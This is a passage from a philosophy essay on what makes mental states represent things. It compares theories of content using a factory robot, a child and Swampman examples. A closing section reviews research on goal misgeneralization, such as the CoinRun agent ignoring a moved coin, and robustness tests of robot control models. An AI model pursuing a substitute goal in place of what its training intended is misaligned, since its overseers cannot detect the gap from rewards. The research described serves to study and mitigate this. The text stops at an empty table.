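An engineer could improve the factory robot in stages, first by moving the camera up the belt so that the robot has to remember each gasket until it arrives at the arm. If someone removes the gasket on the way, the arm will reach for something that is no longer there, much as the nursing robot goes to the wrong drawer. But a memory with only one use is just a delay, and the single rule "press five seconds after seeing a ring" still explains everything the robot does.

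Next she gives it different goals. The belt now carries gaskets, washers and springs, and the foreman can order the robot to assemble pumps, pack spare parts or scrap old stock:

| Part on the belt | Order: assemble | Order: pack | Order: scrap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gasket | Press into groove | Lay flat in box | Drop in rubber bin |
| Washer | Slide onto bolt | Hang on peg | Drop in steel bin |
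| Spring | Push into valve | Stand in tube | Flatten, then drop in steel bin |

If the robot has one state for each of three parts and one for each of three orders, its six states cover all nine combinations. A robot with only fixed triggers would need nine states, such as one that means both "here is a gasket" and "press it into the groove". For *m* parts and *n* orders, the first robot needs *m* + *n* states and the second needs *m* × *n*, so ten parts and ten orders require 20 states in the first and 100 in the second.

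Counting states can exaggerate the saving, because the controller might still list nine instructions, one for each pair. The saving is greater if the controller can construct each movement, using the part to determine the grip and the order to determine the destination. A new part then needs one new grip instead of three new instructions. Separate states also make learning easier. If the supplier starts sending white gaskets, the engineer need only change how this robot recognises a gasket, whereas in the other robot she would have to change three triggers. She could give those triggers a shared gasket detector, but that would add a separate state for gaskets.

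This robot's gasket state no longer directs a particular action, so it is not a pushmi-pullyu state. It is also harder to attribute the robot's behaviour to a single mechanism, although the robot has only nine rules.

Finally, the engineer lets the robot correct its errors. After McCarthy's valve stuck, he imagined a better heating system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. The engineer adds a scale and a second camera over the pump. If a ring won't go into its groove, the robot tries another angle. If that fails, it weighs the ring, finds it is a washer and changes its record from "gasket" to "washer". When the foreman then changes the order to packing, the robot hangs the ring on a peg.

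The change of record matters more than the second attempt. A thermostat also keeps the heating on until the room is warm, but it never corrects its own reading because the radiator is cold. When the improved robot fails at one goal, the failure changes what it will do in pursuit of another. Its later states depend on what it has found out, as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson require, and it would detect a move to the liquorice line. It seems reasonable to say that this robot has a few simple beliefs and desires. If someone thinks it still has too few states or does too little inference, the engineer can add more. Bennett accepts that systems can meet his condition to different degrees and that thermostats don't meet it at all.

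### Why varied surroundings favour beliefs

Such machinery takes resources to build and run, so it is not always worth having. In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the function of cognition is to help creatures deal with complex environments. Flexible behaviour is worth the resources it takes when the things that matter to a creature vary but their connection with what it can perceive stays fairly stable.

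The invented figures for the factory robot's sensor illustrate both parts of this claim. With gaskets in half of 10,000 slots, a robot that always presses fits 5,000 gaskets and wastes 5,000 strokes. A robot that uses the sensor misses about 50 gaskets but avoids 4,995 wasted strokes, so the sensor is probably worth having. If 9,990 of the slots held gaskets, a robot using the sensor would miss about 100 of them and avoid only 10 wasted strokes. The best robot in such uniform surroundings might well be one that senses nothing and always presses. In the scrapyard, where look-alikes are common, a robot using the sensor makes 495 correct presses and 4,280 wrong ones. It would do better never to press if the harm from a wrong press is more than about 12% of the benefit from a correct one.

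This explains why a creature would respond to cues, but a pushmi-pullyu state does too. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny goes further towards explaining beliefs. Other animals benefit from spoiling the cues a creature relies on, through camouflage, mimicry and bluff. A creature that depends on a single cue is easy to fool. Ants, for instance, recognise a dead nestmate by the smell of oleic acid, and will carry a live one out of the nest if an experimenter has daubed it with the acid. In surroundings like these, a creature does better if it tracks important things by several cues at once. If the same information is useful for many purposes, the creature also benefits from having states that aren't tied to any particular response, which Sterelny calls decoupled representations. An animal that knows where a leopard is can flee, warn others or sleep somewhere else.

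Sterelny doesn't think the same argument works for desires. The parts of a body all benefit from its survival, so its internal signals are seldom misleading, and a simple drive such as thirst may be enough to make an animal drink. He thinks preferences become useful when a creature has too many needs and options for separate drives to manage. Similarly, the improved robot can mistake a washer for a gasket, but it receives the foreman's orders clearly along a wire. Separate goal states are worthwhile because of the number of orders, not because washers can be misleading. Variety in the surroundings is therefore a stronger reason to expect beliefs than desires.

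Both accounts concern why creatures came to have beliefs and desires. Even if they are correct, it doesn't follow that a creature must live in varied surroundings to have them.

### A worker at the robot's station

Suppose the original robot breaks down and a woman takes over its station for twenty years. Her surroundings at work are as uniform as the robot's were, and her record is as good. She plainly believes there are gaskets on the belt.

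She differs from the robot in what she would do if things were different. If she picked up a washer, she would feel that it was too hard and put it aside. She could also use the same belief to tell the foreman how many gaskets were left, or to take one home to fix a dripping tap. She may never do any of this, but according to Bennett, what counts is how an animal does or would relate to its actual or possible surroundings. The dispositions in Schwitzgebel's account also include what people would do in situations that never arise.

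After a few years, she may press gaskets into place while thinking about something else. Habit could then explain the movement of her hand as simply as G explains the movement of the arm. But she would still have the belief, and anyone could find this out by asking her what was on the belt. A manager who saw only the finished pumps could not tell whether a belief had guided the work, or even whether a person had done it.

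Someone who thinks actual variety matters can point out that the human worker didn't grow up on the line. She learned about rubber, metal and leaking taps in a much more varied world. That is very likely why she can cope with a washer, but it doesn't show that the same ability would count for less if it had a different origin. Bennett considers what entitles an observer to expect an animal to seek food in ways nobody has yet seen. His answers are evolution and learning, though he remarks in passing that one form of special creation would also do. An engineer who deliberately builds the improved robot is a creator of roughly that kind. If she puts the robot on the old gasket line, where it never meets a washer, it has no occasion to correct itself but keeps the ability to do so.

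The original robot is the opposite case. In the scrapyard its environment is highly varied, but it still only presses washers into pumps. Actual variety is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for belief and desire. They depend on the capacity to cope with variety and to use the same information for different ends.

That capacity always has limits, since a good enough imitation gasket would fool the woman too. How wide it must be is vague, just as it's vague how sociable an extravert must be. Actual variety still matters, because observers can use it to tell which capacities a creature has, and because it can lead evolution, learning or a designer to provide them. A process that rewarded only success on the gasket line would not favor anything more than G, whereas theorems about trained agents connect success at many different goals with having a model of the world.

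The worker's abilities are good grounds for saying she has beliefs and desires, but they don't settle exactly what each belief or desire represents, or explain why a belief caused by a perfect imitation would be false.

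## Rules for deciding what a state represents in a variable environment

If a child mistakes a realistic plastic cone for an ice-cream, her belief is false. To explain why, a theory needs a rule on which the belief represents ice-creams and not plastic cones, even though both can cause it. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which can be compared on three cases: the child in front of the shop window, the factory robot when a gasket switches on state G, and the same robot in the scrapyard when a black washer switches on G. The robot may be too simple to have beliefs, but most of the rules still imply something about what G represents and whether the robot's response to the washer is a mistake.

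### Ideal conditions

Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1984 to count only what would cause a belief under ideal conditions. As Stanley explains in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, Stalnaker thought that a state is a belief because it combines with desires to guide action, and that its causes determine which belief it is:

*A state is the belief that p if, under ideal conditions, a creature would be in it only if p, and because of p or something that entails p.*

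Stanley's example of this kind of relation is a tree, whose rings indicate its age under ideal conditions. A summer drought can produce an extra ring, but rings still indicate age. In the same way, the child's belief is about ice-cream if only ice-cream would cause it in good light and at close range. Stalnaker later explained knowledge in terms of normal circumstances. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his account covers thermostats as well as people.

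It is hard to say which conditions are ideal. Good light isn't enough, because a plastic ice-cream cone can look perfect in good light. The child could find out by licking it, but only if she knows that ice-cream is cold and melts. In *Covariance II*, Cummins argues that this makes rules of this kind circular. They explain a state's content by reliable detection under ideal conditions. But on the computational theory of mind he is considering, people can detect things reliably only by drawing inferences from what they already know. Ideal conditions therefore have to include the right knowledge, which already has content that the rule would need to explain.

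Jerry Fodor replied that nobody needs to describe the mechanism that connects cats with thoughts of cats, as long as there is one. Cummins agrees that it is easy to pick out the mechanism without mentioning content, as whatever was at work on some occasion when a cat caused the thought. But he compares this to explaining temperature by caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, and then defining caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition identifies caloric without explaining it.

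Cummins also doubts that any conditions would remove every error. An Ames room has a sloping floor and walls that look square through a peephole, so viewers with healthy eyes misjudge the heights of the people inside. The only obvious reason to call these conditions less than ideal is that viewers get the heights wrong.

If someone could specify ideal conditions without this circularity, the rule would correctly count the child's belief as false. For the robot, the answer depends on how they are specified. If conditions are ideal whenever the camera has a clear view, G represents a dark disc, because washers switch it on even in perfect lighting, and responding to a washer is not a mistake. If ideal conditions include a supply of only gaskets, G can represent a gasket and be wrong about the washer. Moving the robot to the scrapyard makes no difference on either specification, because the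 rule concerns what would happen under ideal conditions, not what happens where the robot is.

### A learning period

In his 1981 book, Dretske instead held that a state represents what it guaranteed while the creature was learning to use it. Suppose the child's parents taught her about ice-cream using only real ice-creams. During those lessons her state occurred only when there was an ice-cream, and she came to rely on it as a sign of one. After the lessons are over, a plastic cone can mislead her.

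Learners rarely achieve this perfection, as Cummins points out. Dretske could stipulate that only a perfect period counts as learning, but then there may be no such periods. Even if the child came across no plastic cones during her lessons, one would have fooled her, so it is hard to see how her state guaranteed that an ice-cream was there even then. Dretske could treat the absence of plastic cones as a fixed background condition, but this would bring back the arbitrariness in his account of information. The rule also leaves out anything innate.

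In 1986 Dretske revised the account so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He also required that the creature be able to learn new signs of the same thing. He imagined a version of the magnetic bacterium that finds oxygen-free water with both a magnet and a temperature sensor, since surface water is usually warmer, and that can learn to use other cues. No fixed list of cues would match its internal state over time, so the state must represent the oxygen-free water that the cues indicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a fixed list. Dretske might answer that cues the creature could have learned also count.

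Even if that answer works, it only separates distant things from nearby signs of them. Cummins notes that it doesn't separate mice from shrews if both cause the same state, and the same is true of ice-creams and plastic cones. The factory robot never learned anything, so on this rule G represents nothing in either place. Counting its first calibration as learning wouldn't settle whether G represents gaskets or dark discs if the engineer used only gaskets and empty slots, since both readings fit those samples equally well.

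### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own rule, from 1987, concerns how the causes of a state depend on one another. Suppose shrews sometimes make a man think of mice. They do so only because they look like mice, and mice make him think of mice. He could learn to tell the two animals apart, and then only mice would have this effect. Fodor concludes that the thought is about mice, because the effect of shrews depends on the effect of mice and not the other way round. For the child, the rule requires the first of these sentences to be true and the second to be false:

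1. If ice-creams didn't cause her belief, plastic cones wouldn't cause it either.
2. If plastic cones didn't cause her belief, ice-creams wouldn't cause it either.

Cummins objects that the result depends on how one imagines the connection breaking. Applied to the child, his argument gives these results:

| What changes | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Things that look like ice-cream no longer cause the belief | True | True |
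| The things named first no longer look like ice-cream | False | False |

Fodor gets the results he needs only by imagining the first change for sentence 1 and the second for sentence 2. A defender can call this reasonable, since learning to spot plastic is a much smaller change than ceasing to respond to the look of ice-cream. Cummins replies that some people might never learn the difference, and that finding out about fakes might only make them unsure about both. He admits that he has no decisive objection to judging the two sentences differently, but thinks that a rule this complicated no longer explains why a thought is about mice.

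He also describes a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one and wouldn't recognise one, and she has practised on shrews. Her thought is about mice, because only a mouse will do, but if shrews didn't cause the thought, mice wouldn't either. Fodor answers that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry, that Fodor's theory applies to an "intact" perceiver, presumably one whose senses and mind are functioning properly. If so, the theory needs an account of proper function too.

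It is clearer what the robot's state G represents. Gaskets and washers both switch G on by looking like dark discs, and the robot can't learn to separate them. An engineer could modify it to reject either kind. Neither kind's connection to G depends on the other's in the one-sided way that Fodor requires, so G represents a dark disc wherever the robot is, and the robot makes no mistake when a washer switches G on. The child differs from the robot because she can learn, however many plastic cones there are on her street.

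### Success semantics

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that what makes a belief true has to do with the success of the actions it leads to. The modern version of this idea, success semantics, gives the following rule:

*The truth condition of a belief is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it combines with.*

If the child buys the cone because she wants an ice-cream, she will get what she wants only if the cone is an ice-cream. Her belief is therefore false even on the street with only the toy shop, and we can say so without specifying ideal conditions or finding a perfect period of learning.

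The rule needs some changes. Most actions depend on several beliefs at once. A man who goes to the fridge for food needs to be right about where it is and what is in it. Papineau suggests working out the truth conditions of all the man's beliefs together, much as one solves simultaneous equations. Beliefs about the remote past may never affect an action, but Papineau answers that the rule concerns only what would happen if someone did act on them. A few beliefs, such as the belief that there are no agents, couldn't help anyone satisfy a desire even if someone acted on them. Papineau derives their truth conditions from the concepts in them, which also occur in beliefs that can guide action. John Perry's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is harder to answer. The man's success also requires gravity and enough oxygen, and he may have no beliefs about either,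 so having true beliefs doesn't guarantee that he will get his food. Bence Nanay (2013), in *Success semantics*, thinks there are decisive objections to the theory as it stands, but that its core might survive for very simple states that lead directly to action.

Papineau's main objection is that the rule has two unknowns. It explains truth by the satisfaction of desires, but satisfaction depends on what a desire is for, and that needs explaining as much as what a belief is about. Suppose someone suggests that the child believes there is a plastic cone in front of her and wants a plastic cone. Whenever that belief is true, buying the cone satisfies that desire, so the rule fits this perverse interpretation as well as the ordinary one. Let *b* be the kind of thing her belief is about and *d* the kind of thing she wants. The rule implies only that *b* = *d*. Adding that a desire is for whatever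 results from acting on true beliefs would not help, because it gives the same equation.

We need another way to find *d*. Bertrand Russell and, later, J. T. Whyte proposed that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Papineau replies that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that people sometimes stop wanting things because they can't get them. The proposal also has the implausible result that the robot wants its shift to end, because state P stays on until the foreman switches it off. Dretske proposed in 1988 that a desire is for whatever reinforces the behaviour that led to it. But people who can work out how to get something don't always need reinforcement. Papineau has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, and yet he has not come to want to visit the shop for its own sake.

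### From desires to beliefs

Papineau finds the missing value in selected functions. His explanation has two steps:

1. A desire is for the effect that led evolution or learning to keep it, or to keep the ability to form it.
2. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will achieve such effects.

The rules start with desires because beliefs have no results of their own. A belief that the shop is open may help someone buy chocolate, return a jumper or meet a friend, and its function is to help with whichever the person wants.

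Suppose the child kept wanting ice-cream because earlier ice-creams were cold and sweet. They also made her fingers sticky, but that isn't why the desire persisted, so sticky fingers are not what she wants. Under step 2, her belief about the plastic cone is then false. Someone could still say that she only wants something cold and sweet, so frozen yoghurt would also satisfy her, but plastic would not satisfy that desire either.

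Selection could also have kept the desire because eating provides energy, or because energy helped her ancestors have children. Papineau answers that people still want chocolate after learning that it does nothing for their reproductive success. A desire's own function is the result it makes people pursue whether or not they think that result leads to anything further. This answer identifies what people want partly by how they would act on new information, so it relies on their present dispositions as well as their history.

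Ned Block raised with Papineau the case of people whom evolution has made confident, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't be hurt. If this belief has the function of being present even when they are about to be hurt, then its truth condition seems to include their being hurt. Papineau distinguishes a belief's normal function, which is to help satisfy desires, from any special function it may have. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who cares far more about staying unharmed than about winning. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be hurt, he may fight, and his genes may benefit. But if he gets hurt, his belief is false, because it has served only its special function and hasn't helped him get what he most wanted.

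New desires are harder for Papineau's account to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. No earlier burial explains why he has this desire. The desire for sunny weather is also a problem, because it does not produce sunshine and so selection cannot have kept it for that effect. Papineau could reply that these desires are new combinations of old concepts, each of which got its content from simpler beliefs and desires. That is plausible, but he would need to show how the concepts keep their content when they are combined in new ways.

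### How other systems use a state

Papineau's two steps apply to creatures with both beliefs and desires. Millikan's account also covers simpler signals, including pushmi-pullyu states such as the hen's food call. She distinguishes the system that produces a signal from the system that responds to it. The signal represents what must be true for the response to do its job in the way that explains why the response survived.

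The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with beavers, which splash the water with their tails and dive when they hear a splash. When there is no danger, a dive only wastes energy. Beavers still respond to splashes because some dives saved their ancestors, and those dives worked because danger was nearby. A splash therefore represents danger at that place and time. This holds even if most splashes are false alarms, so Millikan's rule doesn't need a uniform environment.

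A successful response depends on many other conditions too. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to flowers, and the flight succeeds only if there are flowers and no predators in that direction. Cummins explains why, for Millikan, the dance represents the flowers and not the absence of predators. Finding flowers is the basic reason that following dances helped bees survive, while the absence of predators is a background condition. He compares this to working out a pendulum's swing, where one can start with length and gravity and then allow for friction, but can't start with friction and add the length afterwards.

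Even so, philosophers disagree about what such signals represent. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and Millikan's account implies that its visual state represents food, because only food helped earlier frogs. Karen Neander thinks that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. She argues that evolution can select a visual system only for responses it is capable of, and the frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value. If selection had produced the robot's controller, the same dispute would arise about G. Millikan's account would support "gasket", because only gaskets make the press worthwhile. Neander's would support "dark disc", because the camera responds to dark discs. On her view, G would be mistaken if it occurred when the slot was empty, but not if a washer triggered it.

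### What gives a machine its functions

Neither evolution nor learning shaped the original robot, so any function it has must come from another source, most obviously its designer. If she made G to guide the arm to gaskets, G represents a gasket, and it is mistaken when a washer switches it on in the scrapyard. But if the scrapyard's owner bought the robot to collect anything flat and black, G has a new function, and the washer is one of the things it should detect. As with Dennett's coin detector in Panama, what the state represents depends on why the device is there.

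The intentions of a robot's designer or owner also have content that needs explaining. The robot's states can still get their content from those intentions, provided that something else explains what the intentions are about.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory allows functions to come from design as well as from selection, learning and past contributions to survival. It also requires a system to bring about its result in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but it would minimally meet it if it also responded to light. The factory robot doesn't meet it, because only a dark ring under the camera can start the arm. On Shea's account, G therefore isn't a representation, whatever the designer intended. The improved robot, which weighs rings and tries again when they don't fit, is a much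 better candidate for having representations.

Training could give a machine functions that nobody specifically intended. Suppose that instead of writing the controller herself, the engineer has a program try millions of settings and keep those that raise the reading on a pressure gauge in the pump. One of the resulting states does what G did. It exists because of its effects, much as an animal's habit does, so it has a selected function in the ordinary sense. But during training, every high reading came from a sealed pump. The program therefore kept the state both because it led to a high reading and because it led to the sealed pump that produced that reading. The engineer wanted sealed pumps, which is a good reason to describe the machine's function as sealing pumps rather than raising the reading, but that reason comes from design, not training.

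In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply the idea of function to AI systems. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses credit applicants. They ask what makes the program apply a description such as "high risk" to a particular applicant, and suggest, drawing on Millikan, that it depends on the function of what the program does. They also argue that philosophers should first remove from their theories of content whatever applies only to humans. This seems right about evolution, since a program could hardly have an evolutionary history like a person's. But without that history, someone still has to decide whether design or training determines a program's function when the two point to different ones.

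Some philosophers rely less on history and derive functions from present contributions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini instead bases functions on regular contributions to an organism's goals, which include survival, reproduction and helping others. For the child, this gives much the same result as selection, because food contributes to these goals and plastic doesn't. The robot has no such goals of its own. If its owner's goals count, G represents a gasket for as long as the owner needs gaskets fitted, and G's content can change when the owner's business changes.

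### Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's implant

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argued in 1997 that selected functions are unnecessary. People who have never heard of selected functions already agree that the child's belief is about ice-cream, not ice-cream-or-plastic. If the causal roles we ordinarily assign to beliefs and desires solve the disjunction problem, that problem gives us no reason to prefer selected functions.

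Papineau concedes this in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. He says his earlier argument showed only that selected functions do better than functionalists' reconstructions of everyday thinking, such as the simple wide account, not that they do better than everyday thinking itself. This concession is important but compatible with his theory. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, and they may likewise recognise what a belief is about without knowing what makes it about that thing.

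Defenders of ordinary causal roles can, however, appeal to more than people's agreement. They can also cite the many everyday truisms about desire, such as that people who have drunk nothing for days will be thirsty. Papineau himself accepts that these truisms settle much of what people want. In terms of the earlier equation, they often supply *d* without any appeal to history, and success semantics then gives *b*. But he thinks they leave gaps. For example, a woman might keep wanting to visit a certain spot in a park without being able to tell whether she wants the flowers, the quiet or something else. On his theory, she wants whichever effect of earlier visits kept the desire going. But one could also test her present dispositions by finding out what she would do if someone dug up the flowers.

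Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's second argument concerns patients who can no longer form certain beliefs because part of the brain has failed. Surgeons give them silicon implants that restore the missing causal roles. It would be absurd for a patient to complain that the implant had no evolutionary history. A defender of selected functions can answer that the implant has a function because a technician designed it. Papineau therefore considers a version in which molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect copy of the implant overnight, and the surgeon uses the copy by accident. The patient would still have no reason to complain, so people seem to care about the causal role and not the history.

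Papineau agrees that people care about the role, but he says his theory is only that in the actual world the states that fill the roles of belief and desire are states with selected functions. He imagines a traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert who finds a pool of liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The traveller would gladly drink it, but that doesn't count against the discovery that water on Earth is H₂O. Papineau argues that merely possible implants are just as irrelevant to his theory, though many actual ones would refute it.

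This reply protects the theory, but if the accidental implant would work just as well, it is less clear why the history matters. Papineau answers that history can help people understand what a state does now. If someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, for example, its original design explains many of its quirks. But as Papineau admits, anyone who already knew a state's present causal powers would learn nothing more about them from its history. His restriction to the actual world is also riskier for machines than for people. Training could produce a state as a by-product, without selecting it for anything it does. If a programmer later connected that state to new parts so that it played the role of a belief, philosophers would have an actual case to judge.

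### Accidental replicas

The best-known example of content without history is Swampman. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming a perfect physical copy of him. A similar accident could produce a replica of the child. The replica would walk up to the shop window, ask for an ice-cream and be disappointed by the plastic. But the replica has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if content requires a selected function, she has no beliefs or desires at first.

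Millikan and Neander accept this result. They think people attribute beliefs to the replica because things so well organised have always come from evolution or design, and that this habit misleads them in such an unusual case. Papineau used to agree, until Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a student at King's College London, asked him whether it would then be all right to kill and eat such replicas. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious, but Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Papineau now says that if words such as "belief" refer to a role, or to whatever fills the role in the situation under discussion, then a merely possible replica can have beliefs.

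According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schulte objects that this is incompatible with reducing content to selection. If the replica's beliefs have content without any selection, something else must give them content, and ordinary people have that too. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) offers a compromise. It allows the replica's states to come to have content, but only if the structures involved persist for a reason of the kind that gives things functions. The replica of the child might soon meet this requirement, since she would keep whichever habits got her real ice-creams. But the compromise still implies that she did not want the first one, which is odd.

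Suppose that lightning strikes the scrapyard and assembles an exact copy of the factory robot. Washers and gaskets both switch on its state G, and its arm comes down. Few people would object to saying that this G represents nothing until someone puts the machine to work. The accident seems to matter more here than it did for the child, although neither replica has a history. This is probably because the copied child could correct herself, whereas the copied robot would always treat gaskets and washers alike. After licking the plastic, the child would change her mind and look for an ice-cream elsewhere, so her present dispositions already favour ice-cream over plastic.

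An accidental copy of the improved robot would be closer to the child. When a ring didn't fit, it would correct its record from "gasket" to "washer". It seems reasonable to call the first record mistaken, even though nobody designed or trained the copy. If so, ordinary causal roles that include correction can explain many mistakes without appeal to history. They can't explain all of them, because a good enough imitation would pass every test that the robot or the child could apply. One could appeal to the tests they would apply under better conditions, but that would raise Cummins's question about ideal conditions again. In those cases, a selected or designed function can still favour the real thing over the imitation as what the state represents.

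The table gives the results for each rule, assuming that the robot reached the scrapyard by accident and was never trained.

| Rule | Child's belief about the plastic cone | What G represents in the factory | Washer in the scrapyard | Replica of the child | Replica of the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal conditions | False, if someone can specify the conditions | Dark disc or gasket, depending on the conditions | Correct or a mistake, depending on the conditions | Same as the child | Same as the robot |
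| Learning period | False, if her lessons were perfect | Nothing | No verdict | No content until she learns | Nothing |
| Asymmetric dependence | False, if Fodor may judge the two sentences differently | Dark disc | Correct | Same as the child | Same as the robot |
| Success alone | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Selected function | False | Nothing | No verdict | No content at first, though Papineau now leaves this open | Nothing |
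| Designer's intentions | Doesn't apply | Gasket | Mistake | Doesn't apply | Nothing until someone uses it |
| Present contribution | False | Gasket, if the owner's goals count | Mistake, if the owner's goals count | Same as the child | Nothing until someone uses it |
| Ordinary causal role, with correction | False, unless the imitation would pass every test | No belief | No belief | Same as the child | No belief |

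## What happens when trained agents leave familiar conditions

The training that relied on a pressure gauge couldn't favour sealed pumps over high readings, because the two always occurred together. Researchers have built coincidences like this into video games and then removed them to see which of the two a trained agent would pursue.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known of these experiments, which used a simple game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The experimenters trained a program to play the game by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever has earned it a reward. The program received 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.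 A computer generated the levels, so the obstacles varied a great deal, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

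Success in training could not have revealed the problem. In the training levels, an agent that was after the coin and an agent that just went right would both have reached the coin and earned 10 points. Reinforcement learning changes an agent only through its rewards, so it could not favour either, and more practice on the same kind of level would not have helped. The reward was correct, since it was given for reaching the coin and not for going right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to go right because that was easier to learn.

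An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so raw scores can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position even a little during training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. Another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

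Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was just going right or heading for the end wall. They trained two networks together, a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead and an actor that learns to choose movements the critic rates highly. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when they made the wall passable, the actor went through it every one of the 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall.

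In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

### Later work on trained goals

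The moved coin is still a standard illustration, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but researchers now know more about when such failures can occur. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare the levels that distinguish two goals must be for ordinary training to miss the difference. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent with the substitute goal loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average, and α is no greater than ε, it can accept this one. For example, if the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels and training stops within 0.02 of the best average, an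 agent that only moves right may be accepted. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is compatible with the large effect of moving 2% of the coins.

Their remedy relies on regret, which is how far an agent's score falls short of the best possible score. A second program chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, so it would keep moving the coin for as long as the agent ignored the coin. They prove that an agent within ε of the optimum by this standard stays within ε of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. The proof also assumes that the trainers can produce the levels that expose a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them, so an engineer who had never thought of washers could not use the method to teach a robot to reject them.

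In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which objects agents prefer when their training has not specified a preference. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Twelve of the agents learned one goal and 96 learned two in succession. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. Training had not required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices mostly fitted a consistent ranking. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest.

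The final reward did not determine this ranking. Agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after learning a second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. These agents choose in an orderly way, much as creatures with preferences do, but nobody could infer the preferences from the reward.

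### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models control a robot using camera images and a written instruction, for example to put the salad dressing in the basket. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with everyday objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with barely visible changes in where things start. Like the gasket line, LIBERO varies so little that a model can score well by repeating movements it has memorised.

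Zhou and colleagues therefore made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. The three models they tested, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. When the objects started in new places, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely on one group of tasks, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time. When the experimenters replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the robot grasped at the place where it usually stood. The robot also made nearly the same movements as usual when the instruction was "xxx".

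Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers seven kinds of change, including changes to the camera angle, lighting and the robot's starting position. OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6% of the altered tasks and in only 0.8% of those with a new camera angle. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 69.6% overall. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8%, compared with 98.2% without alterations, but still had difficulty with new viewpoints and large rearrangements.

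*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a harder test, shows that the problem remains. It put seven models through 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, totalling 13,200 altered attempts per model. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of unaltered attempts but in only 40% to 63% of altered ones. Hiding part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average. Adding a distracting instruction reduced two models' success rates almost to zero, even in its mildest form, while the other five kept at least 60% of their normal success rate.

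How well a robot copes therefore depends heavily on what changes. The results for versions of a single model, π0.5, illustrate this:

| Source of the result | What changed | Success of π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
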